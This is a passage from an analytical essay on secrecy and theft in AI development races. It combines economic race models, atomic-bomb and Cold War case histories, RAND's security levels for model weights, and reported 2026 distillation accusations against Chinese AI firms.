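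In one of their worked examples, the discount rate is 0.1, the hazard is 1 per period, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. As multiples of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping without the rival ever noticing is worth 0.74. If the rival takes two periods on average to learn that a firm has stopped, stopping first is worth about 3.2, more than racing forever. If it takes more than 15 periods on average, stopping first is worth less than racing forever, and there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although there are also equilibria in which both stop. If the average delay is shorter than that, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. As detection becomes very fast, the average distance they go beyond the safe stopping point shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

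The patent-race models leave out a drawback of secrecy. If a leader pauses for safety work in secret, it alone loses time, because its rival can't tell the pause from continued progress and so has no reason to slow down in return.

Faster monitoring doesn't always help, though. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival might never stop under any circumstances. Such a firm is tempted to wait until it sees the rival stop, and it loses less by waiting when news travels fast. Suppose, in the same example, that each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. Both can stop at an agreed time if news takes longer than about 2.3 periods on average. If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 periods, the temptation to wait makes that agreement unworkable, and the firms race forever in every equilibrium. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news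 takes less than about 0.56 periods. Even with instant news, the chance that two willing firms race forever could be as high as 30%.

So a modest improvement in transparency could make a race between distrustful rivals worse. The exact numbers matter little because they come from a stylised example with an extreme hazard. But the mechanism seems realistic, since a government that expects good intelligence about its rival may well prefer to wait for proof that the rival has paused before pausing itself.

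### Whether protecting weights encourages racing

The models above mostly concern hiding capabilities, but the shared danger also complicates the case for preventing theft. If a state expects the loser of the race to steal the winner's AI model, the outcome matters less to it, because both sides will soon have the model. Secure weights make a victory last longer and a defeat more serious, so better security could give both sides more reason to hurry.

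*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. Its "winner's advantage" variable runs from 0, when the winner gains no advantage over the loser, to 1, when the winner takes everything. It depends on hostility, spill-over effects and how quickly winning becomes a military advantage. Theft can be treated as one kind of spill-over, so a country that thought theft would work reliably would expect a smaller winner's advantage.

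The usual reply is that theft shortens the leader's lead and so leaves it less time to be careful. Both claims can be tested with Armstrong's formula for a race with public capabilities, in which the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, or how bad losing would be. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 1, safety is 0.4. If the prospect of theft halved enmity, the leader would raise its safety to 0.8. If it halved the lead instead, safety would fall to 0.2, and if it halved both, safety would stay at 0.4. Security therefore makes this leader more careful only if theft would have reduced its lead by a larger proportion than it reduced enmity.

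This suggests that the timing of the theft matters. Stealing methods or unfinished models during the race mostly reduces the lead, so preventing it should make the leader safer. The argument that security encourages racing is stronger for theft of the finished model after the race, which mostly reduces the value of winning. Secrecy about capabilities weakens that argument somewhat. If each of the two teams knows only its own capability, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety by at most a third instead of doubling it.

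Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model gives the argument more support. A firm cheats to gain a lasting lead, and theft would remove that lead. Suppose the rival could steal the cheating firm's current model as soon as it noticed the violation, and both then raced from the same level. With a hazard of 0.10, cheating would be worth the risk only if the lag exceeded about 11.7 periods, compared with 5.75 without theft. The 11.7 figure comes from a rough modification of their formula and is not a result they prove. The assumption about theft is demanding because the thief would have to obtain the newest internal system at exactly the right moment. A rival that could steal only an older, released model would still be behind.

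The pacing model and Armstrong's also leave out the danger that a thief creates, because in both, only the most advanced developer's system can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which the loser can also affect safety, and find that it becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence on safety grows relative to the winner's. A thief that runs a stolen model without the developer's precautions has this kind of influence.

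*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives a related reason for preventing theft. When competitors are only moderately hostile, or the trailing competitor is not very capable, the trailing competitor does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Theft is a quick way to catch up, so it could lead a rival to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided. The result may be different between bitter enemies. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of this work found that a larger performance gap increases the risk when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low. Security that preserves a large lead over a bitter enemy could therefore make the race more dangerous.

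The reply seems stronger than the argument in most circumstances. Theft can discourage racing only if decision-makers count on it when they decide how fast to go, and few governments would slow down a programme they considered vital in the hope of stealing the result later. But a successful theft shortens the leader's lead whether or not anyone planned for it. The argument also doesn't cover thieves who were never in the race, such as criminals or smaller states. Stolen weights could bring them into it, and in the version of Armstrong's model where capabilities are public, every additional team makes a disaster more likely.

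## Historical cases: the atomic bomb and Cold War weapons

Economists can vary the risk of theft and the risk of alarming a rival separately in a model, but in real races the two tend to occur together. American and Soviet records of the race for the atomic bomb are now detailed enough to distinguish them at several points. In some later Cold War cases, a government deliberately let its rival learn about a weapon.

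### Stopping the fission papers

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction and therefore a bomb might be possible. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris, and asked him not to publish any findings about such neutrons, so that German scientists would not see them. Szilard and Enrico Fermi held back their own results for a few weeks. The Paris group would not wait, and in April it published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. That month, German physicists wrote to two government ministries about the possible uses of uranium.

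The Paris estimate was little help in designing a bomb, but it suggested that a chain reaction was achievable, so any harm it did came mostly from alarming rivals. Szilard's request for secrecy failed because any one group could end the secrecy by publishing, and physicists earned credit for publishing first.

American physicists tried again after war broke out in Europe. In 1940 Gregory Breit organised a committee to review papers on fission before journals printed them, and authors agreed to hold back anything sensitive. American journals soon printed almost nothing on the subject. At Szilard's urging, Fermi also withheld his finding that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested impure graphite and concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and the German project came to depend on heavy water, which was scarce.

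The withholding of Fermi's paper on graphite is the best case for secrecy about fission research. German scientists were already working on uranium, so secrecy could no longer prevent alarm, but it could still keep a useful result from them. Historians disagree about how much it slowed them. Some think that German army scientists knew about the impurities in graphite and rejected a purified form because it cost too much. If so, publishing Fermi's paper might have changed very little.

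### Flyorov and the empty journals

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and a colleague discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, and Flyorov expected foreign physicists to respond. In early 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he searched the foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh. He found no response to his discovery and no new work on fission, and the best-known American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that the United States was secretly trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet work resume.

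The publication ban had therefore kept the methods secret but revealed that there was a project. Flyorov could learn nothing about bomb design from the missing papers, but he could infer that someone thought fission important enough to hide. He could infer this only because physicists had published so much about it until 1940. If the same physicists had kept publishing harmless papers on fission, he would have had much less to notice.

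It is less clear whether Flyorov's letter changed anything. By the autumn of 1941, Soviet agents in Britain had obtained reports that a uranium bomb was feasible, and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, could draw on them when he warned Stalin. The Soviet government ordered research to resume in September 1942 and put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge early the next year. The spies' reports could explain the decision to resume even without Flyorov's letter. His story is good evidence that a rival can detect secrecy, but weaker evidence that detecting it makes the rival work harder.

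The British reports contained technical findings and also showed how seriously Britain took the bomb. Still, Soviet alarm was mild, and Kurchatov's programme stayed small for the rest of the war, when the Soviet Union had lost much of its western territory and had little to spare for a weapon that might not work.

### What the spies obtained

General Leslie Groves directed the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, the project's security officers wanted to keep out both enemy and allied spies, and to stop politicians, the public and most of the project's own scientists from seeing the whole. They largely succeeded against the Axis powers and Congress, but failed against the Soviet Union. Groves was particularly afraid that Congress would discover the budget and cut it off. He said after the war that his security apparatus had concentrated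 more on leaks and indiscretions than on disloyalty. The FBI and army intelligence, which were hostile to each other, shared the job of catching spies.

Soviet spies made up less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's employees, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall gave Moscow the design of the plutonium implosion bomb, in which conventional explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it is dense enough to sustain a chain reaction. Other material covered how to separate uranium isotopes and plans for the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, supplied a 162-microgram sample of uranium-235.

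Soviet officials received the implosion design from two sources, which reassured them that the FBI had not planted it. This mattered because the programme's leaders had reason to fear execution if the first test failed. The design also helped them get around a shortage of high-quality uranium ore, which the United States and Britain had tried to buy up worldwide. Separating enough uranium-235 from the poorer Soviet ore would have been slow and expensive. That ore was adequate for making plutonium, but a plutonium bomb needs the more complicated implosion design. By failing to guard the design, the Americans also made their control of uranium ore less effective.

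The Soviet Union tested its copy on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved roughly two to three years. Michael Gordin is more sceptical in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009). He points out that Soviet scientists checked and rechecked everything the spies sent, and he leaves open whether the spying saved any time, though he grants that it "surely saved much uncertainty". Holloway's figure is an informed judgement, not a calculation. But checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, so the spying seems to have saved at least some time.

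Stalin at first refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared that the United States would intervene. According to the historians John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev, he agreed in 1950 partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans. Nobody can show that the Korean War would have been avoided without the Soviet atomic spies, but a delay of even a year or two in the Soviet test might have mattered.

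Theft can also alarm the victim. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe suggest that the exposure of the spy Alan Nunn May in 1946 may have reduced the chance that governments would place nuclear weapons under international control. When the leader in a race discovers a spy, it learns that its rival is closer to catching up and less trustworthy than it had thought.

### Hiroshima and Stalin's response

Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project long before President Truman hinted at a new weapon in July 1945, but he did not give the Soviet bomb the highest priority until the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. Two weeks later he created a special committee under Beria with authority over money, materials and labour, and the programme grew from a small scientific effort into a national industry.

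Several years of secret and quite accurate spy reports had led to only a small Soviet bomb programme, which became enormous after the bombing of Hiroshima. The explosion taught Soviet scientists almost nothing about how to build a bomb, so the programme grew because of alarm. The spy reports could have been mistaken or planted, but the destruction of a city left no doubt that the bomb worked. The bombing also showed that the United States was willing to use the weapon, which no technical document could have established.

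It is hard to measure how much Hiroshima sped up the Soviet bomb programme. Germany had surrendered in May, so the Soviet Union had more engineers, factories and money to spare in August 1945 than a year earlier. Stalin would probably have expanded the programme somewhat even without the bombing.

The formula introduced earlier, T = (W − s)/e, allows a rough comparison of the harm from theft and the harm from alarm. With stolen material and a crash programme, the Soviet Union needed about four years after Hiroshima to test a bomb. If the crash programme worked e times as fast as a calmer one would have, the calmer programme would have taken 4e years with the same stolen material, so alarm shortened the American monopoly by 4e − 4 years. On Holloway's estimate, theft shortened it by two to three years. The two harms are equal when e is between 1.5 and 1.75.

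| How much faster the alarmed programme worked | Years of monopoly lost to alarm |
|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 1 |
| 1.5 times | 2 |
| 1.75 times | 3 |
| 2 times | 4 |

Alarm did more damage than theft if Hiroshima sped up the Soviet programme by more than three-quarters. Nobody has measured the speedup, and construction does not get faster in proportion to spending. But the programme was so small before Hiroshima that it is easy to believe its speed doubled.

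Better secrecy could not have prevented this. The United States could use the bomb or hide it from Stalin, but it couldn't do both.

### The Smyth Report

Five days after Hiroshima, the American government published an account of how it had built the bomb, written by the physicist Henry Smyth and soon known as the Smyth Report. Its supporters argued that citizens of a democracy ought to know about such a weapon, and that the Soviet Union would easily learn most of the contents anyway. They also expected the report to improve security. Tens of thousands of people had worked on the project, and journalists were already questioning them. A single approved text showed everyone what they could discuss and let the government choose what to leave out.

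According to Gordin, the report revealed the scale of the American effort, hinted at which approaches might work, and suggested by its omissions which probably would not. Soviet managers used it as a guide to isotope separation, a checklist of problems to solve, and a textbook for thousands of engineers new to the field. Unlike the spies' material, which very few Soviet scientists could see, the published report was available to anyone.

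The report probably caused little additional alarm, since Stalin had just seen what the bomb could do. Its main effect was to make copying easier. Stalin had decided to follow the American route as closely as possible because he thought it the fastest and most reliable. The report described the programme mostly in outline, but a rival with that plan benefits from knowing which route the leader took, even without the engineering details.

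Groves's critics thought the general outline mattered more than the technical secrets, and Gordin judges that in the late 1940s they were more right than wrong. But neither side knew how much the Soviet Union had already stolen. The outline was more useful to a reader who also had 10,000 pages of detail from spies, which filled some of the gaps the censors had left. An AI developer that weighs each disclosure separately could make the same mistake by publishing something that is harmless to most readers but gives a rival with a spy the information it was missing.

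### When revealing a capability destroys it

During the Cold War, American officials often had to decide whether to tell the Soviet Union about a capability it didn't know of. Political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long have studied these decisions. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) concentrates on what they call clandestine capabilities, which work only while they are secret. Unlike a new tank, a method of disabling the enemy's missiles may stop working once the enemy learns about it, because the enemy can find and repair the weakness.

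A hidden capability cannot deter a rival who doesn't know it exists. A government can announce the capability without proof, but the rival may not believe it. Proving that the capability works may show the rival how to defeat it.

In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it by other means and when they doubt that the adversary can respond with countermeasures. Two cases from the 1980s illustrate the extremes. East German intelligence sources described an American programme called CANOPY WING, which could allegedly interfere with Soviet military command systems. The United States had nothing equivalent, and the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so American officials had strong reasons to keep the programme secret. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the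 Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The release exposed some of the American ability to intercept Soviet communications, but the method was not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their communications.

The tracking of Soviet missile submarines lies between these extremes. In the 1960s the American navy tracked these submarines very successfully and kept this secret for fear that the Soviet Union would make them quieter. John Walker, a navy communications specialist, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union late in that decade, and his spy ring revealed the capability. The Soviet navy responded with quieter submarines, and Green and Long report that the United States took years to recover part of what it had lost. But the Soviet response was slow, and Cote's history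 of the contest dates truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s.

The theft did harm in this case because the Soviet Union could benefit from knowing that the American tracking system worked, even without copying it. Since the spies had stolen news of an achievement, keeping that news secret served both to prevent theft and to avoid alarming a rival.

The Soviet Union also changed where its submarines operated. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, describes how longer-range missiles allowed them to stay in "bastions" near home, where ships and land-based aircraft could protect them. American officials' public statements may have encouraged this. Perse (1986), in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, suggests that they may have led Soviet planners to expect attacks on missile submarines and prepare to defend them. But the Soviet navy also had the Walker material,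 the longer-range missiles and an old preference for defence, so it is difficult to say how much effect the statements had.

Holmes thinks the choice between concealing and revealing is less stark than it appears, because a state can show what it can do while hiding the technical data. For example, a navy could show that it can sink ships at a given distance without explaining how its missile finds them. This works only if the rival cannot infer the technique from the achievement.

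Green and Long describe a more elaborate case from the 1980s, in which American intelligence apparently fed the Soviet Union false information about stealth, the technology that makes aircraft hard to detect by radar. The aim was to let Moscow know that stealth worked while misleading it about how. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth aircraft. The deception may have contributed, but the Soviet Union's weakness in electronics could also explain it.

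Allison and Herzog (2020), in *Correspondence*, challenged Green and Long on the risk that clandestine technology will spread. Apart from developing countermeasures, a rival that learns about a capability may build its own, and so may states outside the original contest. Green and Long published a reply alongside the challenge. Their own conditions already cover part of the problem, since a capability that others could soon develop gives its owner only a short advantage, leaving less to lose by revealing it. Deception about how the capability works would also slow imitators. Neither point helps much when learning that something is possible is enough to start other states working on it, as with fission in 1939.

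The diffusion risk is more relevant to AI, because an AI leader has little reason to fear countermeasures against most capabilities. Like the tank in Green and Long's example, a model that writes good software is just as useful after a rival hears of it. A model that has found flaws in a rival's computer networks is closer to CANOPY WING, since the rival can repair the flaws once it learns of them.

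### Making the rival spend on the wrong things

A leader may even want its rival to react. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken (2020) argues that the United States can reveal weapons to make a competitor spend money where it does the least harm. Mahnken heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American defence research institute. His historical cases come mostly from US competition with the Soviet Union in bombers and missile defence.

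Soviet leaders cared intensely about protecting their airspace. Mahnken reports that from 1945 to the early 1960s they spent more on air defence than on nuclear weapons, and that air defence still took about 15% of the military budget after missiles had made bombers less important. American strategists therefore expected that a new bomber would lead the Soviet Union to spend even more on radar and interceptors, leaving less for weapons that threatened the United States.

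| Programme | What the Soviet Union could learn | Soviet response |
|---|---|---|
| B-1 bomber | The United States developed it openly from the start | Continued investment in air defence, and a bomber of its own that the B-1 influenced |
| F-117 stealth aircraft | Press reports on stealth from 1975, official confirmation of the research in 1980, and the aircraft itself in 1988 | Air-defence budgets that grew by 8% a year after deployment |
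| B-2 stealth bomber | Its overall cost in 1986 and its appearance in 1988 | Attempts to obtain its secrets, and no effective defence by the end of the decade |
| Homing Overlay Experiment | Four missile-defence tests in 1983 and 1984 | Serious concern about American missile defence, but no clear figure for extra spending |

These programmes differ in how deliberate the disclosure was. Mahnken treats the B-1 as an ordinary open programme whose publicity had a strategic use, and the two stealth aircraft as classified programmes that the government later revealed. Of these, he presents only the Homing Overlay Experiment as a case study of selective disclosure, in which a government reveals something specifically to provoke a response.

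The unveiling of stealth aircraft was less strategic than is often claimed. An article in War on the Rocks counts the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 among the successes of revealing weapons selectively. But Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced stealth in August 1980 partly to deflect election-year criticism of the Carter administration for cancelling the B-1. The announcement shocked the programme's managers, though they would soon have needed budgets too large to hide. The Reagan administration, which had accused Carter of playing politics, waited until just after the 1988 election to show the F-117.

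The Soviet response is equally hard to interpret. A budget that grows by 8% a year doubles in about nine years, a considerable cost for a weak economy. But Mahnken does not show how fast it would have grown without stealth, and the Soviet military had been spending heavily on air defence for decades. The larger figures came from people who stood to gain from them. In 1987, while asking Congress to pay for bombers, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger claimed that America's ability to penetrate Soviet airspace had already forced Moscow to invest the equivalent of more than $120 billion in air defence.

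Stealth also shows that secrecy against theft can hold after secrecy about achievements has failed. Within a year of the first studies, the Soviet Union knew from the American press that the technology existed. In 1981 the FBI discovered that a Hughes engineer had sold Moscow information about the B-2's radar. Yet in 1985 American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least another decade. They had some confidence in this judgement because Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, had been spying for the United States since 1977. Few governments know enough about a rival's research to predict how the rival will use disclosed information.

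The air force ranked security above performance, schedule and cost in the B-2 programme, and secrecy may have added 10 to 15% to the price. Secrecy can also make a weapon less useful. Mahnken gives the example of the *mitrailleuse*, an early machine gun that the French army developed in the 1860s. The work was so secret that the army had few chances to learn how best to use the gun, which made almost no difference in the war with Prussia in 1870.

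The Homing Overlay Experiment tested whether an interceptor could hit an incoming missile warhead. Its directors secretly planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work. Before the fourth test, the directors removed the explosives but made the target easier for the interceptor's infrared sensors to find, and officials announced a hit. The deception was first meant to hide the true state of the programme, and later to make the Soviet Union waste money on its own defences.

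The Pentagon then gave up on the deception. It was hard to manage and used staff that managers wanted elsewhere, and officials worried that if Moscow discovered the bluff, it would doubt American technology in general. Tim Weiner of the *New York Times* reported in 1993 that the rigged test had also misled Congress. Mahnken cites memoirs in which Soviet leaders took American missile defence seriously, but these mostly concern Reagan's programme as a whole. They also describe leaders who found a competition in missile defence unattractive, which fits poorly with a plan to make them overspend.

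Perhaps the clearest example of misdirected spending in Mahnken's report was unplanned. The Soviet Union spent heavily to develop the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile to counter fast, high-flying American aircraft such as the XB-70 bomber. The United States never deployed most of those aircraft, and its bombers switched to flying low, where the Soviet weapons were poorly suited to stop them.

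Exaggerating a country's strength can also provoke its rival into spending more on weapons that threaten it. In 1955 the Soviet air force arranged a flypast of its few M-4 bombers to suggest that it had many more. American estimates of Soviet bomber strength rose, and the next year Congress voted extra money for American bombers.

China appears to have tried the opposite approach. Mahnken writes that its military long concealed new weapons to prevent a concerted response, and began to display them more openly around 2015. This is a nearly pure case of secrecy to avoid alarming rivals. But the concealment coincided with a long period when the United States was occupied elsewhere, so the slow American reaction doesn't prove that it worked.

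Mahnken's strategy helps only if the alarmed rival spends its money on something other than catching up. In the earlier formula, Soviet radar stations added to military spending without raising e. A rival alarmed by an AI breakthrough would probably buy chips and hire researchers, which could help it close the gap. AI may have no equivalent of air defence for the rival to spend on instead. Mahnken doubts that the United States can repeat its Cold War approach against China, because the Soviet economy was a fraction of the size of America's, and China's is not so weak.

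### How far the cases carry over to AI

Historians have only one race for the first atomic bomb to study, and they know how it ended. Flyorov is an easy choice as the example of conspicuous silence because he was right, which risks overlooking any officials who drew the wrong conclusion from gaps in a foreign literature. Green and Long rely mainly on one long undersea contest, and Mahnken chose his cases to support a policy he recommends. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu use formal models partly because of such limits in the evidence. They point out that states usually conceal or exaggerate their military power, which makes the record uneven and often biased (full text reproduced by The Republic of Agora, 2024).

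Successful secrecy is easy to miss. The United States flew a stealthy surveillance aircraft called TACIT BLUE 135 times between 1982 and 1985 and did not acknowledge it until 1996. If the Soviet Union never learned of it, there was no reaction for historians to study. Failures such as the Walker ring leave evidence, including trials, confessions and new Soviet submarines, so the published cases probably make secrecy look less effective than it was.

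The comparison between the atomic bomb and AI is weakest for model weights, although proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI tend to assume that the secrets are alike. A thief with stolen weights and enough computing power could have the finished model running within days. Soviet scientists received the implosion design in 1945 and still had to mine uranium, build reactors, extract plutonium and train a workforce before they could test it four years later. Stolen algorithmic insights are more like the bomb design, because the thief still has to build and train a model.

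## The record of theft and copying from AI companies

Historians can now read much of what Soviet spies sent to Moscow about the atomic bomb. Nobody has comparable records for AI, so judgements about theft rely on estimates of what attackers could do, a few public cases, and accusations by companies and governments. Most of the accusations concern distillation, a kind of copying that doesn't require breaking in.

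### RAND's five levels for weights

RAND (2024) identified 38 ways to steal model weights, ranging from tricking an employee to a military takeover. It then grouped attackers into five classes and described the protection a company would need against each. The classes differ mainly in the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget |
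|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people for several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people for years | Up to $1 billion |

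Insiders have far less money than the other attackers in their class, but they already have access. The biggest jump is from SL4 to SL5, with a hundredfold increase in the attacker's budget. The most capable states can carry out more than 100 SL4 operations a year, but only a handful at SL5. A company with SL4 protection is therefore reasonably safe unless one of these states makes it a top priority.

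RAND offers the levels as benchmarks, not requirements. It expects that a system at any level from SL1 to SL4 would likely stop the attackers it is meant to stop, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim this. In 2024, some measures needed against the most capable states were not yet feasible. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 protection would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

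RAND also listed measures that companies could adopt within a year, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access. None was in wide use at the time.

### Why insights are harder to contain

Weights are easier to guard than insights, partly because a company can keep them in a few places. From SL2 upwards, RAND's benchmark requires weights to be kept only on servers, not on laptops, which removes many of a thief's options. A company can't confine insights this way because researchers need them for their work, so each insight is kept in many places and a thief needs to reach only one of them.

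Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights. Most also apply to weights, but six are specific to insights, including reading someone's screen over their shoulder and drawing information out of a researcher in conversation. The 20 experts consulted by the RAND team were most worried about human sources. They also thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and former employees. A company's own AI tools are a newer risk, because a coding assistant with access to all the company's code might reveal a secret to an employee who isn't supposed to know it.

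Even the most valuable insights can be easy to steal. The transformer is the network design behind today's language models, and its attention mechanism is simple enough that someone could have leaked it in a phone call.

The five insight levels match the same five classes of attacker. Each level adds to the one below it and assumes that the company also protects its weights, since weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

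| Insight level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Software that detects intruders on important devices |
| 2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, and exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Formal compartments with codewords, monitoring of staff behaviour, and a ban on personal devices for research |
| 4 | Networks cut off from the internet, shielded rooms, strict travel rules, and false information planted to trace leaks |
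| 5 | Separate staff for each of the most secret compartments, no remote work, and living quarters on site |

The first two levels are close to ordinary good practice. Staff begin to notice the restrictions at the third, and the last two would change how the whole company works. Having separate staff for each compartment would be especially awkward in AI research, which often combines ideas from several areas. The experts mostly agreed that strong protection would be costly and would be needed against capable states, but they disagreed about whether particular insights justified it. Those with a background in intelligence tended to consider shielded rooms essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

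Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole a year's progress could reach the same performance with about a third of the computing power, and could use the methods again in its next model. But it would still need chips, data and engineers. A thief without these could run stolen weights on rented computers, but could do little with stolen insights except sell them.

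### How well companies protect their models

In 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah, Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, repeats her judgement that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen thinks better protection would require isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and less access for employees, all of which could slow the companies' research. She also argues that the companies need more help from the American government.

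Anthropic had already conceded much of this in an August 2026 risk report. It acknowledged that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and added that it did not think any leading developer had reached the necessary level. This admission is better evidence than the anonymous rating, because a company has little to gain by telling customers that its security is inadequate. It also fits the rating well, since SL3 protection is supposed to stop insiders.

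Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to cooperate on the problem. OpenAI replied that security was one of its main priorities and that it had several layers of protection, some of which use AI, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply.

OpenAI had tightened its security by July 2025, after accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek had copied its models. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes biometric locks, internal systems that stay offline unless given special approval, and rules that allow employees to discuss a project only with colleagues cleared for it. OpenAI said it was not responding to a specific incident. Biometric locks and isolated networks are among RAND's measures for its fourth security level,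 but adopting them doesn't put a company at that level if a thief can still use another route.

If the rating is right, the companies can probably keep out criminal gangs, but an ordinary operation by a leading state agency has ten times the people and money of the attacks SL3 is meant to withstand. Such an operation would cost up to $10 million, far less than the billions of dollars that developers spend on their strongest models. SL3 protection is still worth having because it reduces the number of groups that can steal the weights. A state that stole a model would also probably try to keep it from others, whereas a criminal gang might sell it to anyone.

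### Known cases of theft

Most of the public cases involve less than a complete model. *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026) mentions one prosecution, the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer over AI trade secrets. The accused was an insider, which RAND's experts might have expected.

ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, a model it had not released to the public. But access to a model doesn't give someone its weights, and the company can cut off that access once it notices. The same is true of stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI keys from companies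 they had hacked and used one for about three weeks.

Anthropic also says that hackers it links to the Russian state stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. They learned the system's design, components and suppliers, as well as the details of an unannounced product. They were after military drones, not a leading AI model, but the case shows how much a state-backed group can learn from a single software package.

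No theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. In autumn 2026, Reuters reported that few cases of stolen weights are known, in its coverage of letters by Representative Ro Khanna.

How reassuring this is depends on how often such a theft would become public. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and a state that had stolen a model would want to keep using it quietly. The victim might never notice the theft, or might tell only the government. American officials faced much the same uncertainty after the Manhattan Project.

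Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a leading model's weights. If one theft in five became public, the lack of a confirmed case should lower that estimate only to 44%. If four in five became public, the estimate should fall to 17%. The one-in-five rate seems closer to the truth for a company at SL3, whose defences are not designed to stop the most capable thieves and may not detect them either.

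### Distillation

A rival can also learn from a model by using it. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one to imitate the answers. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's ability but has different weights, and its developer never sees the stronger model's weights. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. American companies object when a rival distils their models without permission, usually through fake accounts.

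On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that, according to the agencies, these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) since 2024 from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this.

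Anthropic published its own figures the same month. It accused seven Chinese companies and counted exchanges (each a request to Claude and its answer) for five of them. The last column shows the average rate, counting May to July as three full months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
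| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

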